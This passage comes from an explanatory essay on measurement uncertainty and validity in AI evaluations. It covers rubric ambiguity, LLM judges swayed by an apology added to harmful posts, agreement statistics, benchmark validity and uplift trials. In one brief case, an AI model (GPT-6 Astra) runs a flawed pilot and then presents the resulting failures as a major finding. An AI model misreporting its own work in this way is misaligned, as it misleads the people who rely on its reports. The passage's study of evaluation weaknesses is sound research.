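This result depends heavily on the assumption. When the assumed value is 0.2 or below, the usual method picks the best judge, and squared error on response sets, which Guerdan and colleagues recommend, picks a worse one. Mistral Small's score rises from 0.06 to 1.00 down the table, which suggests that it accepted "toxic" for almost every comment. Such a judge scores well when nearly every comment counts as toxic, but it would be little use for distinguishing toxic comments from the rest. The case shows that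 we can't tell which judge is best without knowing what the raters would have accepted. It is weaker evidence that the proposed method finds the best judge.

The final version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models and reports a largest loss of 31%. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible. Otherwise, evaluators can collect response sets, or collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use that sample to estimate F. In the simulations, one rating per item on a task with a "maybe" option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a task without one.

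Definitional uncertainty describes all of this well. The four undecided people are like a technician who notices that two different thicknesses both fit the description "the thickness of the sheet". A psychometrician who saw only the forced choices would find low agreement and might wrongly conclude that the raters need more training.

### When the rubric doesn't say which criterion matters more

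A rubric can define each criterion precisely and still leave the verdict open. Suppose it asks whether an answer withholds working steps and whether it warns that breaking into someone else's car is a crime. Answer A refuses in one sentence, so it passes only the first criterion. Answer B explains the wedge and the rod but includes the warning, so it passes only the second. If the first criterion has a weight of w and the second has 1 − w, A's lead over B is

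w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

If the rubric allows any w from 0.4 to 0.7, A's lead ranges from −0.2 to 0.4, so the rubric doesn't determine which answer is safer. Two judges can agree on every pass and fail and still disagree about which answer is safer if they use different values of w. If the evaluator narrows the range to 0.55 to 0.7, A always wins, but people with different ideas of harm may not accept that range.

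Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested what judges do in such cases. They use the term "silent value completion" for when a judge names a winner without stating the extra assumption this requires. Their benchmark, TradeoffBench, uses simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion, so a program can verify which of five criteria each answer meets: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word.

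In the main test, the judges received a verified list of which answer in each pair was better on each criterion, so they didn't have to read the answers. They were told that an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The instructions prohibited weights, priorities and majority voting. Of the 4,200 pairs, 2,566 had a clear winner, 289 were equal, and 1,345 were conflicts that the judges should have left undecided.

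Six open-weight models, run without a reasoning mode, got every clear case and every equal case right. But they also named a winner in some of the conflicts, from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the answers. In 577 cases, a model picked the same answer both times, and it was always the one that was better on more criteria, matching what the prohibited majority vote would choose.

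Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. But reasoning can't supply the missing weights when there is no rule. GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, read the actual answers and, with the rule, named no winner in any of 400 presentations of conflicts. When the instructions left the trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176 of them, 119 times without stating its assumption.

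The rule also failed to settle some comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers, for another reason. In 23 pairs from the MultiPref dataset, four people agreed on which answer was more helpful, which was more truthful and which was more harmless, but the criteria favored different answers. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. Each time, it applied the rule correctly to its own scores on the three criteria, which differed from the people's judgments.

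People also differ in how they score the criteria. Pan and colleagues applied the same rule to the scores of individual human raters in MultiPref. The rule contradicted a rater's overall verdict in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average scores of the other three raters. Using one other rater's scores instead of the average had about the same effect.

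An evaluator who fixes the weights may therefore still have a definitional problem, because "harmless" also needs a definition. The 28.8% doesn't establish how much of the disagreement comes from that word. Some raters may have been careless, and others may have noticed errors that their colleagues missed. Asking the raters which ratings they would have accepted for each criterion would help to separate these explanations.

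The choice of weights matters particularly for safety. In HUMAINE, another set of human comparisons, one of the four criteria is trust, ethics and safety. If every weight must lie between 0.20 and 0.40, an answer that loses on safety but wins on the other three criteria always wins overall, by at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If the safety weight can be as high as 0.55, the lead can fall to 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so the winner depends on the weights chosen. This applied to 238 of the 30,425 comparisons that Pan and colleagues examined. That is a small share, but these are the cases in which a less safe answer might win because it is better on the other three criteria.

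### What an apology does to a safety rating

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether judges respond to features unrelated to harm. They took an answer containing ten posts that promote the chemtrail conspiracy theory and added an apology and a refusal at the start, without changing the posts. They made similar changes to the other answers in their data and asked the judges whether the original or the edited version was safer, with a tie as the correct verdict.

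Nine of the 11 judges preferred the version with the apology. GPT-4 Turbo chose it more often than the original by 97 percentage points. Command R chose the original more often, by 49 points, and the apology had almost no effect on Command R Plus.

The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models, which is how evaluators normally use judges. Adding apologies to all of one model's answers raised its share of wins by up to 15 points. Changing which answer came first changed the results by up to 29 points. Length mattered much less than people often assume, as longer versions with the same meaning changed the results by less than 2.5 points. When judges favored one version in the original-versus-edited test, it was usually the shorter one.

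All 11 judges are models from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. *HarmMetric Eval* notes that many evaluators use a cruder method: they search an answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count it as a refusal if they find one. This method has the same weakness by design, because it would count the chemtrail posts as a refusal if they began with an apology.

Definitional uncertainty doesn't explain these results. Under any sensible definition of harmfulness, ten harmful posts are no less harmful when they follow an apology, and a judge may still respond to the apology when given a more detailed rubric. Metrologists could call the apology an influence property, but validity theory better explains why it matters. Safe answers often begin with an apology, so judges may have learned to treat one as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reduced the effect by combining judges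 with different biases, but no combination removed it.

### How well do people and AI judges agree about harm?

Evaluators often defend an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. This percentage can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. If two judges each label 95% of answers safe at random, they will agree on about 90% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement. They equal 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

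Two studies compare AI judges with people in this way. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked whether AI responses showed a specific fault described in a rubric. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), annotators decided whether counselling replies were harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues instead compared six AI judges with one another, both on advice in regulated fields and automated decisions about people, and on answers to requests about violence and similar harms.

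| Comparison | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA*, judge and people | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| *MHSafeEval*, judge and people | 77.9 to 86.8% | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues, six judges on violence (English) | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues, six judges on advice (English) | 73.8% | −0.04 |

The raw figures for *EUDAIMONIA* and *MHSafeEval* overlap, but the corrected figures are far apart. When nearly all answers get the same label, though, a few disagreements can push the corrected figures close to zero, so it is best to look at both the raw and corrected figures.

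The judges had to say whether each response was safe, and their explanations suggest that they agreed so little on advice because they defined "safe" differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while the other judges mostly called it safe. Haiku also had the highest alpha of the six when it rated paraphrases of the same advice, so repeating the ratings would not bring it closer to the others. Metrologists would call the excess disagreement dark uncertainty. The judges agreed much more, with an alpha of 0.90, on whether an answer to a request about violence was a refusal.

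*MHSafeEval* may overstate agreement, because its comparison left out replies that an annotator had marked as neutral. Those may well be the replies for which the rubric supported more than one rating.

Some evaluators use agreement between people as the standard for an AI judge. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had two judges and three people rate 80 samples for severity on a five-point scale, and reports that the judges met or exceeded this standard. Such results are a good reason to use the judge in place of another person. But if people disagree because the rubric is unclear, the judge has only matched their level of agreement on an unclear task.

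People sometimes agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI-generated responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Differences that small can hardly explain why an AI judge's ratings depart from theirs.

Harm often produces more disagreement than that. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, rather than answers. People's education and experience of toxic behaviour helped to predict their ratings, in ways that depended on the prompt. The disagreement therefore isn't just carelessness, and the average rating depends partly on whom the evaluator recruits. The benchmark deliberately includes prompts that divide people, so it doesn't show how common disagreement is.

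Many evaluators don't report the statistics needed to see any of this. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no agreement figure corrected for chance. Agreement within the survey also depended on the question. Caban and three AI models classified the papers independently, and they largely agreed on which ones lacked such a figure (alpha = 0.83). On the vaguer question of whether a paper's agreement statistic was suitable, the share they found inadequate ranged from 61% to 84%.

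Judges can agree closely even when a rubric is unclear. In Pan and colleagues' main test, whenever a model picked the same answer in both presentation orders, it picked the one that was better on more criteria. Any two models that did this on the same pair would have agreed, even though the rule didn't determine a winner. AI judges may fill gaps in a rubric in similar ways because they learned from similar text.

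Agreement also doesn't prove that the ratings measure harm. Suppose half the answers in a validation set are safe, and that 80% of the safe answers and none of the harmful ones begin with an apology. A judge that checks only for an opening apology would agree with people on 90% of the answers and have a kappa of 0.80, which is better than the judge in *EUDAIMONIA*. Two such judges would always agree with each other, and both would rate the chemtrail posts as safe if an apology were added at the start.

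Evidence about harm therefore has to come partly from outside the ratings. If the evaluator defines harmfulness as the number of working steps an answer gives an untrained thief, they could give the locked-car answer to untrained people, let them try it on a car with the owner's permission, and count the steps that work.

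## What do AI capability and uplift scores measure?

Letting untrained people try out an AI system's instructions on a real car is slow and expensive. Many capability benchmarks are easier to score because a program can compare each response with an answer key, and nobody has to interpret a rubric. But the key only determines whether an answer is right, so someone still has to say which ability the questions test.

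Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how people who publish benchmarks deal with this. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these, 2,189 had the word "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

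| What the reviewers found | Share |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% of papers |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of the definitions |
| The paper gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of papers |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% of papers |

In 41% of the papers, the definition was widely accepted (the first share multiplied by the 52.2% of definitions that were not contested).

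The first two rows describe different problems. If a paper doesn't define what it measures, readers have to guess what the score refers to, which is definitional uncertainty. A contested definition can still be precise. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested concept, and an evaluator could define it in great detail without persuading everyone that the definition is right.

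The 53.4% probably overstates how well the field does, because the reviewers also counted papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured what users want. The percentages are also rough. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52. Questions such as whether a definition is "contested" leave some room for interpretation, as a harmfulness rubric does.

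Even with a correct answer key, a benchmark can miss part of the skill it is meant to measure, or test other skills as well. Bean and colleagues mention the AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence of how well an AI model calculates with larger numbers. 21.1% of the benchmarks also tested formatting, because they required answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation for data. A model that solves a problem but misplaces a bracket may lose the mark. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately or allowing retries.

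### Do benchmarks for the same ability agree?

If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank AI models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal, based on what each benchmark's creators said it measured. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because the scores depended heavily on formatting. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated the correlation between the two model rankings. The idea comes from Campbell and Fiske's table of traits and methods, but these benchmarks were not designed to cover every combination of concept and method.

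Benchmarks for the same capability mostly produced similar rankings, but benchmarks for different capabilities often produced rankings that were just as similar, with summarization the only exception. For instance, a ranking by reasoning was about as similar to a ranking by knowledge as to another ranking by reasoning.

Desai and colleagues also looked at individual questions. They fitted Rasch's model to pairs of benchmarks, first giving each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. They compared how well the two versions predicted held-back answers using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one.

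| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement in AUC from using two abilities |
|---|---|
| Two for knowledge | 0.002 |
| One for reasoning, one for knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two for reasoning | 0.016 |
| One for refusal, one for over-refusal | 0.062 |

Using two abilities helped slightly less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. The last row shows that the method can detect a large difference. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it turns down harmless ones. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks.

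Safety benchmarks agreed much less. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two benchmarks for the same concept was often near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are bad. The benchmarks may define "bias" differently, and two sound benchmarks could then easily disagree. Distinguishing a poor measure of bias from a good measure of another kind of bias requires reading the definitions, which are often too vague to help.

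BBQ is a bias benchmark, and developers of commercial models often report its accuracy score as their only result on bias. But BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Reading the questions can explain why. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. A new model that scores higher than the old one may therefore be better at reasoning without being less biased.

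This is a problem of validity, not definition, because BBQ accuracy is clearly defined as the share of questions a model answers correctly.

The method of scoring also affected the rankings. Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those that used an AI judge tended to rank models alike, whatever they were supposed to measure. When Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks that used a judge with all the others, knowing that two benchmarks were meant to measure the same concept no longer helped to predict whether their rankings agreed. Concept and method may overlap here, since refusal is easier to test with open questions than arithmetic is. But one refusal benchmark used multiple-choice questions, and its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the refusal benchmarks with a judge. This looks much like School B, where pupils' scores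 on a reading test were more closely related to their scores on other written tests than to their teacher's opinion of how well they read.

### Larger models do better at almost everything

Model size could be a less worrying explanation for why reasoning and knowledge scores agree, just as age explains why children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores. Models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) usually score higher on almost any benchmark, so two benchmarks could agree closely even if they tested unrelated abilities.

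Suppose that two benchmarks correlate 0.80 across a group of models, and that each correlates 0.85 with size. The correlation among models of the same size would then be

(0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.28

Most of the agreement would have come from comparing small models with large ones. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out a general ability of this kind.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compares two existing ways of inferring capabilities from benchmark scores. Social scientists use factor models, which psychologists also use to analyze questionnaires. These don't account for the size of the AI model, and the main "capability" they produce turns out to be largely a stand-in for size. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict performance from size or from a summary of other scores. These don't account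 for measurement error, so the quirks of particular benchmarks get counted as part of a capability.

Kearns's own model, which he calls the structured capabilities model, combines scaling laws and factor models. In it, an AI model's size affects its capabilities, and its capabilities affect its scores, with some error added at the last step. He fitted all three to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. His model gave a more parsimonious fit than the factor models, and it no longer had a dominant factor. It also predicted scores better than the scaling laws did on benchmarks it had not been fitted to.

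The comparison with shoe size is imperfect because bigger feet don't make a child read better, while a larger model, given enough training data, does become better at many tasks. Kearns's design accounts for this difference, since subtracting the whole effect of size would remove some real ability along with the confounding.

Good predictions on new benchmarks are useful evidence that the estimated capabilities aren't just quirks of the old benchmarks, but they don't establish what the capabilities are. Researchers still have to look at which tasks go together and choose a name such as "mathematical reasoning", and Borsboom would want to know how that capability produces right answers. The approach is also harder to apply to the strongest commercial models, because their developers usually keep parameter counts secret.

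### Two measurands from one exam

A benchmark can measure more than one thing even if nobody disputes its questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) was designed to have questions that most people find easy and that AI models still sometimes get wrong. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in each family test the same skill but differ in details such as names or the order of clauses.

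Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of answers that are right. Kelly and colleagues mainly use a stricter score, the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, or 16 right answers in a row.

Suppose that a model gets three of the questions in a family right all six times and the fourth right five times. Its ordinary score is 23 out of 24, or 96%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six attempts at the fourth question, and only 5 of them avoid the wrong answer. The strict score for the family is therefore

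1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15 = 33%

The five best models had ordinary scores of 96 to 98% but averaged 86% on the strict one. Here are the two scores for four of the models:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on the first score and by 29.4 on the second. The order of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon reverses between the two scores, although both gaps are smaller than the margins of error.

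The two scores have different measurands, like the average thickness of the metal sheet and its thickness at the thinnest point. "How reliable is this model on easy questions?" could refer to either. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a question and would notice a silly answer can use the first score. A company that runs a long chain of automatic steps, where one mistake spoils the result, needs something more like the second.

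The strict score also reflects how a model's mistakes are distributed, which the ordinary score doesn't. The top five models averaged about 97% on a single try. If their mistakes had been scattered at random, they would have got 16 in a row right only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the time. The actual figure was 86%, because their mistakes were concentrated on a small number of questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time.

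Other choices are part of the definition too. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, and Kelly and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure because the questions were harmless. Without that rule, Claude's strict score would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%. The mix of questions matters even more. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score was 97.5% on mathematics and following simple procedures but 69.9% on vision, so an exam with fewer pictures would have made it look much more reliable.

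Once all of this is settled, a question of validity remains. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had got it wrong. That makes sense for finding weaknesses, but the scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. The comparison with people is also incomplete. Four people each answered one question from every family, once, and were right 91% of the time on the families that made it into the exam. Nobody tested whether they could get 16 in a row right, so we don't know how people would do on the strict score.

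### When the index and the work disagree

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also tests AI models on tasks taken from its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version of this test, which had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning research. Each model received roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

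Epoch's researchers graded the work by the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with about 65% each, although GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two on the index.

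The index doesn't seem to suffer from much definitional uncertainty, because Epoch decides which benchmarks go into it and how to combine them. But a place at the top of the index doesn't prove that a model can do a researcher's job, at least at Epoch. Finding this out required giving the models some work, because a metrologist could not have discovered it by checking every step of the calculation.

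Hong and colleagues give some reasons for the gap between benchmark scores and real work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the benchmarks. In October, the models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that called for judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them such short outputs that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models.

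An index can also hide differences between its parts. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an earlier version of the index. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Which model was "more capable" depended on how much weight software engineering deserved, and an employer who needs a programmer would give it more weight than one who needs a mathematician.

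The hand-graded scores also depend partly on luck, because each is an average over only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. Two models with the same average, like the leaders in October, could then easily differ by ten points across Epoch's work as a whole.

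The percentage is also hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% does not mean a model is 65% of the way to replacing a person, since it may have satisfied the easier parts of the rubric. They say that any of this work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human employee had submitted it. They also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time. If every task counts equally, adding a twelfth task with a score of 100% would raise an average of 65% to 68%. So the measurand is something like "performance on the parts of Epoch's work that AI can't yet do", and it will change as AI models improve.

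Epoch is also an unusual workplace, so its tasks are better evidence about research organizations than about workplaces such as hospitals. Still, a model's score on a researcher's actual work is much more direct evidence of whether it can do that job than its score on exam questions.

### Uplift is a difference between two groups

All of these scores describe an AI system working alone. For many decisions, the question is what people can do with its help. A developer deciding whether to release a model may want to know how much it would help a criminal, and an employer may want to know how much faster it would make the staff. Both are asking about uplift:

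uplift = average result with the AI system − average result without it

Uplift can't be observed in one person, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI help. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to two groups, one with AI help and one without, and compare the groups' average results.

The word "uplift" leaves a lot open. Suppose that we want to know how much a chatbot helps people open a locked car, with the owner's permission. These are invented results for five trials in which one group has the chatbot:

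| People | Task | Other tools for both groups | Time | Success with chatbot | Success without | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Open the car | None | 30 minutes | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Untrained | Open the car | Web search | 30 minutes | 55% | 40% | 15 points |
| Untrained | Open the car | Web search | One day | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Locksmiths | Open the car | Web search | 30 minutes | 98% | 98% | 0 points |
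| Untrained | Write correct instructions | Web search | 30 minutes | 85% | 60% | 25 points |

All five numbers could be accurate. "The chatbot's uplift" can refer to values from 0 to 40 points, and recruiting more people would only make each number more precise. The definition has to specify the participants, their task, the comparison group's tools and how much time everyone gets.

A definition of uplift also has to specify how to compare the success rates with and without the chatbot. If a chatbot raises the rate from 1% to 2%, the difference is one percentage point and the ratio is 2. If it raises the rate from 50% to 51%, the difference is still one percentage point, but the ratio is 1.02. For a rare and terrible crime, the ratio may matter more than the difference.

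These choices are less arbitrary than the choice of a point on the metal sheet, because the decision usually suggests an answer. A developer worried about thieves should study people with a thief's skills, and let both groups use the tools a thief would already have. The first trial in the table would greatly exaggerate the risk, because thieves can search the web.

The comparison tools are the hardest part to keep fixed. "Web search" now includes AI-written answers, which it didn't a few years ago. A trial repeated a year later could find a smaller uplift from the same chatbot because the comparison group has better tools.

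### A speed-up of 1.8

One way around this is to compare two AI models instead of comparing a model with no AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot of this kind. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They all had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

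People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours. METR reports this as a speed-up of 1.8 (8/4.4).

The design specifies most of what the locked-car trials left unspecified. Because everyone had the same task, the people with the better model couldn't choose harder work, as they might in their own jobs. But the result is the uplift of Fable 5 over Opus 4.6. To find the uplift over working without AI, we would also need to know how long people without AI take to reach the same performance. If they took 12 hours, the speed-up would be 1.5 for Opus 4.6 and 12/4.4, or about 2.7, for Fable 5.

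The same data could give different figures for uplift. Suppose that a script takes 60 minutes to run, and that people with the older model cut this to 30 minutes after eight hours of work. People with the newer model reach 30 minutes after 4.4 hours and 27 minutes after eight. They reach the 30-minute mark 1.8 times as fast, but their final script takes only 10% less time to run. The speed-up also depends on which run time we use as the target. If both groups quickly found the obvious improvements, and reached 40 minutes after 2.5 hours with the older model and 2 hours with the newer one, the speed-up to that point was only 1.25.

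Measuring "active human time" is another choice. Suppose one person works for 4.4 hours over two days while the newer model runs experiments overnight, and another works for eight hours over the same two days. The newer model has saved almost half the labour, but the script isn't ready any sooner. An employer who pays by the hour would want the measurand to be active time, while one with a deadline would want it to be elapsed time.

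### What a precise definition of uplift doesn't fix

Even if everyone agrees on the definition, a trial can get the answer wrong. Take the second locked-car trial, with success rates of 55% and 40%, and suppose it has 50 people in each group. The standard error of the difference is

√((0.55 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 50) = 0.099, or 9.9 points

A measured uplift of 15 points is then compatible with no true uplift. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 540 people in each group.

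Larger groups don't help if people break the rules. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses the chatbot and does as well as the chatbot group, the comparison group's success rate rises from 40% to about 44%, and the measured uplift falls from 15 points to about 11. This problem is likely to get worse as people become used to having AI at hand.

People who give up can also bias the result. Suppose the comparison group has 100 people, of whom 40 would succeed, and 20 of those who would have failed go home early. If the researchers leave out those 20, the success rate rises from 40% to 50% (40 out of 80), and the uplift shrinks to 5 points. Researchers can avoid this by counting everyone who started and treating giving up as failure.

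Participants may also try harder, or less hard, because they know which group they are in. Researchers can't hide from participants whether they have a chatbot, but in a trial like METR's, they could hide the names of the two models, although an experienced user might guess them.

Metrologists would call all of these ordinary random and systematic errors, because the uplift in the definition has a value and the trial estimates it badly. Validity concerns whether that value is the one people care about, which is particularly difficult to establish for dangerous abilities. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use a harmless substitute or a written test. The last row of the invented table shows how much that could matter, since people who can write correct instructions may still be unable to carry them out.

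METR's trial has a milder version of this problem. Making a script run faster is a well-defined task with an obvious measure of success, and Hong and colleagues found that AI models do best at well-defined tasks. The speed-up may be much smaller for choosing a research question or working out what a result means. Suppose that 40% of a researcher's time goes to tasks like METR's, and that the newer model speeds those up by 1.8 but doesn't affect the rest. The researcher's work as a whole would then take

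0.60 + 0.40 / 1.8 = 0.82

of the time it took before, which is a speed-up of about 1.2. Anyone who reads the 1.8 as the uplift for research in general is assuming that the 40% is really 100%.

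## How can a score report both kinds of doubt?

METR's speed-up of 1.8 is easy to misread when somebody quotes it alone, and so is a harmfulness rate. Suppose that an AI model answers 700 prompts, and that the rubric tells a judge to flag "harmful" answers without defining the word. Evaluators could defend at least five readings of it. In this invented example, each reading counts everything that the one above it counts, and something more:

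| An answer is harmful if it contains | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions for a serious crime | 84 | 12% |
| Or incomplete instructions for a serious crime | 105 | 15% |
| Or instructions for a minor crime | 126 | 18% |
| Or advice that could injure the user | 154 | 22% |
| Or insults to a social group | 196 | 28% |

The five rates have a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points. If we treat the prompts as a random sample, the standard error of a 19% rate is √(0.19 × 0.81 / 700), or 1.5 points. A developer who publishes "18%, with a standard error of 1.5 points" reports the sampling uncertainty but leaves out the variation among the five rates, which is about four times as large.

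Testing the model on more prompts reduces only the smaller one:

| Prompts | Standard error from sampling | Standard deviation between readings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 7,000 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 70,000 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Suppose the developer has promised not to release a model with a rate above 20%. This model meets the limit under three readings and exceeds it under two. With 7,000 prompts, we could be more certain of each of the five verdicts, but they would probably still split three to two.

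More data can make a published interval more misleading. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. Three AI judges scored the same matches with five wordings of the instructions. Messing checked how often a 95% interval based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all the judges and wordings. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the interval narrowed around the result of a single judge and wording.

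### Splitting the variance by source

Psychometricians can handle this with generalizability theory, which would also have given the metrologist's figure for the child's height. It estimates a separate variance for each source of error instead of using a single error term, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. The sources, such as prompts, raters or occasions, are called facets. A researcher first estimates how much each facet contributes to single ratings, then calculates how uncertain an average over any number of prompts and readings would be:

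variance of the average = P/n + R/m + I/(n × m)

Here n is the number of prompts and m the number of readings. P is the variance between prompts and R the variance between readings. I is the interaction, which arises because the readings disagree about some answers and not others. (It also includes any leftover error.) In the example, the readings agree on 588 answers and disagree on 112. If we score a harmful answer as 1 and any other as 0, the estimates are:

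| Source | Variance of a single rating | Share of that variance | Share of the variance of a rate from 700 prompts and one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.116 | 75% | 4% |
| Readings | 0.004 | 2% | 95% |
| Interaction | 0.035 | 23% | 1% |

The choice of reading hardly matters for a typical answer, since most answers are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. But it accounts for most of the uncertainty in the published rate, because averaging over 700 prompts divides the other two variances by 700 and leaves the variance from the choice of reading unchanged.

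Messing found something similar with real safety scores. He had three AI judges rate 141 answers from four AI models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. Differences in the judges' overall severity made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers made up another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions alone contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error but cost nine times as much.

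Averaging over judges helps if they make different mistakes. But if they interpret "safe" differently, averaging their scores has the same drawback as averaging the laboratories' results for different fractions of the lead.

The calculation also requires a decision about each facet. A researcher treats a facet as random if the conditions tested stand for a larger set, and as fixed if the conclusions concern only those conditions. This changes the standard error considerably:

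| Claim | Readings | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate under the middle reading | Fixed | 18% | 1.5 points |
| The average rate under these five readings | Fixed | 19% | 1.3 points |
| The average rate under all defensible readings | Random | 19% | 3.1 points |

Fixing the reading removes the spread only by narrowing the claim. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows the same effect with simulated data in which three AI judges rate how appropriately language learners ask a professor for more time. The generalizability coefficient, a measure of reliability between 0 and 1, is 0.93 when the judges are treated as a random facet and 0.98 when they are treated as fixed. Kishore considers the higher figure legitimate if the researcher claims only to describe those three judges' ratings.

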